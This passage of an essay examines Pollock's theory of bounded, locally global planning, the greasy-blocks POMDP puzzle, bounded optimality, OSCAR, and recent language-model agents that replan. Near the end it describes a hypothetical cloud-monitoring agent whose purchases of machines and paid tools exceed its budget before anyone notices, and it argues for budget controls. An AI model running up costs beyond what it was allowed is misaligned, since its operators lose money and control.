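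Under Pollock's principle, switching to repair is rational because it raises the expected value of the master plan by 1. The principle doesn't count the effort of finding that out. The two theories could fit together, since a filter is one way to choose which changes the loop should examine. But combining them carries a risk, because once the overloaded trip is part of the truck's plans, making two trips is incompatible with them, and the filter would discard that option unless the override caught it.

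The philosopher John Horty later worked with Pollack on judging an option in the context of an agent's existing plans, which may make it better or worse than it would be alone. This is close to what marginal expected value measures. *There's More to Life Than Making Plans* (Pollack and Horty, 1999), a survey of their approach, treats assessing alternatives as one of several tasks, which also include tracking commitments, monitoring the environment and "metalevel control", which means managing the agent's own reasoning. Pollock's loop assesses alternatives but has no comparable account of how the agent should manage its reasoning.

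### Getting stuck

An agent that makes only small improvements can reach a point where every small change makes things worse, although a large one would help. In the truck example, the agent would be stuck with the overloaded trip if it considered adding only one new trip at a time. The principle permits the agent to add both new trips at once, but an agent can't try every combination. With 30 adopted plans and ten new ideas, there are 2^40, or about a trillion, ways to choose which old plans to keep and which new ones to add.

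Pollock replies that the agent should build one new plan at a time and then consider changing the old plans that conflict with it. This solves the petrol station example. It can be extended to the gold and silver example if the agent finishes repairing the master plan before judging the change. Replacing the overloaded trip with the gold trip leaves the silver undelivered, which gives the agent a reason to plan a trip for the silver. The method is less promising when the agent has no such reason to consider a larger change. For example, a robot with twenty stops may have a route that it can't shorten by swapping any two stops, even though a completely different route would be shorter.

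The principle itself never leaves an agent stuck, because replacing the whole master plan also counts as a change. But this brings the theory closer to optimizing than Pollock suggests. If no change of any size would raise a master plan's expected value, the plan is optimal. Pollock calls this endpoint "mythical" and does not require the agent to reach it. Still, his agent ranks master plans the same way an optimizer does. The difference is whether the agent must find the highest-ranked plan before its choice is rational.

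### Deciding when to stop

Pollock says that an agent should act on the current state of its reasoning when it has to act. That moment may be clear, as when a rover faces a sandstorm. More often, the agent could act now or think a little longer, and thinking longer may help but also has a drawback. The agent then has to decide how long to plan. If it should think about that decision too, it has to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end.

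Thorstad describes the same regress for someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person can choose an amount, or first choose a method for choosing it, or, before that, choose a way of selecting the method. Jon Elster proposed ending the regress by satisficing at some level and then acting. Thorstad replies that this doesn't help, because a satisficer must still choose a standard and a search order, and could deliberate about those choices too.

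Simon held that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, and some theorists have extended this idea to the regress. Thorstad objects that this conflates judgements that can differ. A person may sensibly decide not to double-check a quick answer to a puzzle, and the answer may still be foolish. Thorstad prefers to judge each level separately, distinguishing whether an action is rational from whether it was rational to deliberate in a certain way. Most agents face only the first few levels, and at higher ones the rational thing may be to do nothing.

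Pollock could accept this separation. His principle would govern which changes an agent makes to its plans, and another principle would govern when it goes on looking for changes. He could not accept the rest of Thorstad's view so easily, because Thorstad holds that the rational option at each level is the best one available. A more practical solution is to build in a stopping rule that the agent doesn't have to think about, which lets it act even though the rule will sometimes be wrong. The override mechanism of Bratman and colleagues works this way. The designer sets how easily the mechanism interrupts the agent, though Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might eventually adjust the setting itself if it notices that it is wasting time or missing opportunities.

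### Efficient parts and an efficient whole

The philosopher Adam Morton raises a broader objection in his review of Pollock's *Thinking about Acting*. Pollock defends his procedures one at a time, arguing that each makes good use of limited resources. Morton answers that a combination of maximally efficient procedures may not be maximally efficient. For example, an agent might make rough plans quickly, then spend more time than it saved on finding and repairing conflicts between them. A slower planner that coordinated its plans from the start might do better overall.

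Morton also doubts that taking one's limits into account makes decisions easier. A traveller choosing a paperback at an airport would apparently have to treat each book as part of a plan, and compare those plans within an outline plan for a large part of life. He concedes that this objection is partly unfair, because Pollock argues at each stage that the calculations are manageable, and lets the agent keep its broad plan of life for as long as it works well enough. Morton calls this attitude "something vaguely like satisficing". But he sees no argument that combining careful calculation about details with a looser approach to overall direction is a better compromise than the alternatives. He adds that people make slips, and that a procedure that needs less computation may be harder to follow correctly. This last point matters more for advising people than for designing robots.

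Pollock can reply that he never promised the most efficient method. He allows that different planning algorithms may suit different agents and circumstances, and it would be odd for him to reject optimal plans as a goal and then demand an optimal way of planning. But he still needs a reason to think that his method does better than its rivals, and the separate arguments for its parts don't give him one. To get one, he would have to compare working planners, and he thought it was too early to build them.

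## What this means for building autonomous agents

Pollock wanted his theory to change how engineers build planning programs. In his view, programs that search for an optimal plan might suit a mail-delivery robot but cannot, even in principle, scale up to a planetary rover. A rover needs what Pollock called an evolutionary planner, which never finishes planning and acts on the best master plan it has found so far.

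In *The Need for an Epistemology*, Pollock illustrates the kind of agent he had in mind with a story about a Mars rover. A rock fall disables the rover's solar panels and radio antenna, and it has to reach its lander before dark, on battery power and over unfamiliar ground. Then a haze signals a sandstorm, which will eventually make the lander move to a canyon. The rover has enough power to try the landing site or the canyon, but not both. It uses what it has learned in a week on Mars to plan a route around quicksand and estimate that the lander will probably still be at the landing site.

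The rover's final choice is an ordinary comparison of expected values, which an optimizing planner could make as well as any other planner. The hard part is first working out what the options are and how likely the lander is to have moved. No designer could have supplied that information before the mission.

### Three hundred greasy blocks

Pollock also posed a puzzle that he thought existing planners could not solve, although people find it easy. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and each block removed earns $100. Every block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a dry block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The agent has 300 chances to push a button. Between pushes, it can pay $1 to look at the table and see which blocks are left, but it can't see which are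 greasy.

The best plan is to push each button once and never look. The first push on a block works with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53 on average. If the first push fails, the block must be greasy, so a second push is worth much less.

| Push | Chance of removing a block | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| First push on a block | 0.55 | $53.00 |
| Second push, without looking | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 | $2.50 |
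| Second push, after a look shows the block is still there | 0.1 | $8.00, before the cost of the look |

With 300 blocks and 300 chances, pushing one block twice means leaving another untouched, which costs the agent at least $45. Looking can only lead the agent to choose a push worth $8 when one worth $53 is available, so the dollar spent on it is wasted. No push is worth more than $53, so no plan can be worth more than 300 × 53 = $15,900, and pushing each button once achieves this.

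Pollock reports that everyone he tried the problem on quickly found this plan. He also surveyed the decision-theoretic planners of the time and concluded that none could solve the problem and most could not even represent it. Both tests were informal. He does not say how many people he asked, and he judged the planners by analysing their methods. In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, he even allows that two existing planners "might well return the desired plan", though without establishing that it was optimal.

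### Why listing the states fails

The natural formal model of the puzzle is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process the agent always knows which state the world is in, but in a POMDP it receives only partial information, such as a view of the table that does not show the grease. The agent therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and updates it after each action and observation. An untouched block is greasy with probability 0.5. If the agent pushes it once and sees that it is still there, the probability rises to 1. If the block is gone, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

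An exact planner works backwards from the last step. Let V*ₖ*(*b*) be the most that an agent with belief *b* can expect to gain in its remaining *k* steps. Then

V*ₖ*(*b*) = max over *a* of [R(*b*, *a*) + Σ prob(*o*/*b*, *a*) × V*ₖ*₋₁(*b*′)],

where R(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate gain from action *a*, the sum runs over the possible observations *o*, and *b*′ is the updated belief. The equation defines an optimal policy, but a planner that solves it by listing cases will never finish the blocks problem. Each block is on or off the table and greasy or dry, which gives 2^600 states, or about 10^180. Pollock says that this is 52 orders of magnitude more than the estimated 10^78 particles in the universe. The gap is actually about 102 orders of magnitude.

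Pollock also says that the agent could reach more than 301^300 beliefs, or about 10^744. This figure is too high because it allows up to 300 pushes for every block, when there are only 300 pushes in all. Without any looks, there are about 10^179 ways to divide up to 300 pushes among the blocks, and each gives a different belief. Looking adds more beliefs, but far too few to reach Pollock's figure. But no computer could list even 10^179 cases, so his objection to listing them still holds.

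The puzzle shows that a particular method of searching for optimal plans fails, not that agents should stop looking for them. Pollock's volunteers found an optimal plan, and a few lines of arithmetic prove it is optimal. As Pollock observes, people think about the states their own plan might lead to and ignore most of the rest.

### Splitting the problem into parts

Planners can also avoid listing states by exploiting a problem's structure. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) surveys such methods. *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* (Boutilier and Poole, 1996) applies the idea to POMDPs. Its method stores the probabilities in Bayesian networks, which record only the direct dependencies between variables, and uses that structure to compute a policy.

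Pollock pointed out that planning for each block separately gives the wrong answer, even though the blocks look ideal for it because each one's grease is independent of the others'. If there were only one block, he says, the best policy would be to push, look, and repeat until the block was gone. (Looking less often would be slightly better, because a greasy block usually survives.) Looking after every push takes an average of 5.5 pushes per block and earns $83.50 per block. An agent that did this for one block after another would run out of pushes after about 55 blocks and earn only about $4,550.

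The separate plans go wrong because they don't account for the limit on pushes. A planner can correct this by charging each plan a price, say $10, for every push it uses. The first push on a block is then worth $43, and any later push loses at least $2, so the best plan for each block is to push once and not look. The 300 plans together use exactly 300 pushes, and any price between $8 and $53 gives the same result. This method builds the full plan from plans for single blocks. Pollock saw "no obvious way" to do that, but he did not claim that splitting up the problem could never work.

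Pollock also offered a harder version in which exactly half the blocks are greasy, so that learning about one block changes the probabilities for the others. A Bayesian network can represent this version with fewer than 46,000 probabilities, not the 2^300 he argued it would need. The network can take the blocks in order and include a running count of the greasy ones. If *c* of the first *i* − 1 blocks are greasy, then block *i* is greasy with probability (150 − *c*)/(301 − *i*).

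Locally global planning also handles the original puzzle well, because the agent can reach the optimal plan through small changes. Adding a first push raises the master plan's expected value by $53, and replacing a repeated push with a push on an untouched block always improves the plan. The puzzle therefore supports Pollock's advice to build plans piece by piece, but it doesn't favour his theory over a well-designed optimizer.

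### Sampling instead of listing

Another group, point-based planners, finds approximate solutions by calculating values only for a sample of beliefs. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes two obstacles to exact planning. The number of states grows quickly with the number of features, and the number of plans covering different possible observations grows exponentially with the number of steps. An early point-based planner, from 2003, handled a simulated game of laser tag with 870 states.

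Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, went much further. Their planner starts from the agent's current belief, simulates many possible futures, and spends more simulations on the actions that have gone well so far. The agent then takes the most promising action, observes the result and plans again. The planner could play a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states because it never had to list them.

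This planner behaves much as Pollock recommended, since it acts on the best plan it has found in the time available and then continues planning. But it also ranks actions by their estimated expected value over the rest of the task, and its choices approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. A designer can therefore build an agent that searches for the optimal choice but can act before finding it. Pollock's claim that optimizing methods cannot scale up is wrong if it rests only on the number of states.

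Pollock's rover still needs a simulator that produces realistic consequences for any action the planner tries. Engineers can write one for Pac-Man, but a rover on a new planet has to learn how red sand behaves before it can simulate driving over it.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) kept optimality but applied it to the agent's program instead of its plans. Let *M* be a machine with a certain speed and memory, and let V(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the expected value of the agent's behaviour when program *l* runs on *M* in the environments *E*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on *M* has a higher value.

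Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each second it spends planning. One program plans for a second and finds a plan worth 10 points, for a total of 9. Another plans for five seconds and finds a plan worth 13, for a total of 8. The first program is better although it produces a worse plan. This score includes what the robot loses by thinking, which Pollock's principle leaves out. It also applies to the program as a whole, so it avoids Morton's worry that efficient parts may not make an efficient agent.

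Unlike an optimal plan for an unlimited future, a bounded-optimal program is sure to exist if each program's value is well defined, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs. Designers still have to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct such programs for simple machines with deadlines, using an automated mail sorter as their example. They also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine.

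The approach leaves optimizing to the robot's designer, who has more time and computing power than the robot. Pollock's difficulty remains for the rover, because the designer needs to know which environments the rover is likely to meet. The approach is compatible with Pollock's design, since the best program for a rover's computer could well be an endless loop that improves a master plan. To show that it is the best, Pollock would have to compare that loop with other programs.

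### What OSCAR could do

OSCAR could plan, though not in the way that Pollock's theory of decisions requires. *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (Pollock 1998) describes an experimental planner for OSCAR that finds plans by reasoning about them instead of running a search algorithm, and that accepts those plans defeasibly. In one demonstration, OSCAR is in a library and needs to find out the time. It has the information that it can walk from the library to a clock and that reading the clock once there would tell it the time. It reasons backwards from the goal and arrives at a plan to walk to the clock and read it.

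Pollock chose this method because an agent often discovers what it needs to know only after it has started planning. Most planners of the time relied on a human operator to list the conditions and effects of every action beforehand. In Pollock's example, feeding his cat normally takes just a can of food and a bowl, but the plan fails if the cat is chasing a mouse or is frightened by the dishwasher. The little weight the cat gains is normally irrelevant, but it matters if the cat is balanced on a board that is about to collapse. An operator would have to solve the planning problem first to know exactly which conditions and effects to list.

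According to Pollock, the experimental planner built plans in roughly the same way as UCPOP, an established planner of the 1990s. Because it did not weigh probabilities and values, it could not calculate the expected value of a plan or the marginal expected value of a change. Pollock also reported that OSCAR could reason in real time with about 100,000 beliefs in its database, but this is not evidence about locally global planning.

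Pollock apparently never finished a program that used locally global planning. One of his research grants aimed to develop a decision-theoretic planner within OSCAR, according to a summary on the funding website Grantome. In a later grant, he again proposed to use OSCAR's reasoning for such planning, with Mars-style rovers as an example. He wrote in the 2006 paper that he was "not yet ready to implement" because more theoretical work remained. A later overview of OSCAR describes work on the planner as under way, and he died in 2009.

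The unfinished planner would have had to estimate probabilities that it did not know. Suppose 20% of the ground on a planet is quicksand, rising to 50% where the ground is red and 60% where it is powdery. The rover has no figures for ground that is both. Pollock proposed the estimate

Y = *rs*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *r* − *s*) + *rs*),

where *a* is the general rate and *r* and *s* are the rates for the two signs. Here it gives 0.24/0.28, or about 86%. The estimate is too high if redness and powderiness usually occur together for the same reason, since the second sign then adds little new information. Pollock would let the rover use it until it had evidence of such a connection.

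### Agents that revise their plans

Other researchers have since built agents that make partial plans, act and plan again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues modelled one in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). It examines a limited number of states, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. They used the model to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, including its mistakes. In one example, an agent uses its only key to get closer to a gem, then finds that it needed to collect two other keys first. Replanning can't help because the agent can't get the first key back. Pollock's agent risks the same kind of irreversible mistake whenever it acts on a plan before noticing a better one.

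Agents built on language models plan in settings closer to that of Pollock's rover than to Pac-Man. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that older planners searched within a model that engineers had written, whereas current agents must also work out, while acting, what their tools do and which observations matter. Foster concludes that current agents generally cannot compute an optimal policy over all possible futures and must look for an adequate course of action within their limits. The paper presents no experiments, but its description of what agents in an open environment can know matches Pollock's.

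Experiments with these agents suggest that revising plans helps. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) used one language model to write a plan for a task on a website and another to carry it out. On a test of 165 tasks, the system completed 43.6% when it kept its original plan and 53.9% when it rewrote the plan after every step, a difference of 17 tasks. Each new plan could use what the agent had just seen, such as a list of search results. But the system did not calculate whether the new plan had a higher expected value than the old one, so the result does not test Pollock's rule for deciding which revisions to accept.

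Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, come closer to that rule. They define the advantage of planning as the expected value of acting on a new plan minus the value of continuing with the old one. An agent should plan again when

expected value with a new plan − value with the old plan > cost of planning.

The left side of the formula resembles Pollock's marginal expected value, except that the agent must estimate it before it knows what the new plan will be. The right side includes the time and computation that planning takes, and the disruption from changing plans too often. Paglieri and colleagues found that planning before every action made agents worse at long tasks, and that never planning also limited them. They then trained agents to choose when to plan. The agents learned this from rewards, without calculating the two sides, so they do not implement Pollock's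 principle either. Still, the results suggest that an agent running Pollock's endless loop would need some way to limit how often it replans.

Foster argues that such limits should be part of an agent's design. An agent monitoring a company's cloud computers might respond to a fault by renting more machines and running paid diagnostic tools. Each step may look reasonable at the time, but together they could exceed the agent's budget before anyone notices. Foster recommends budgets for money, time, computation and risk, with controls that predict an overrun and intervene before it happens. Pollock's agent would catch some overruns if its master plan included the cost of every purchase. But its principle counts only the costs of carrying out plans. A language-model agent also pays for each word of its deliberation, so it could exceed its budget just by looking for a better plan.
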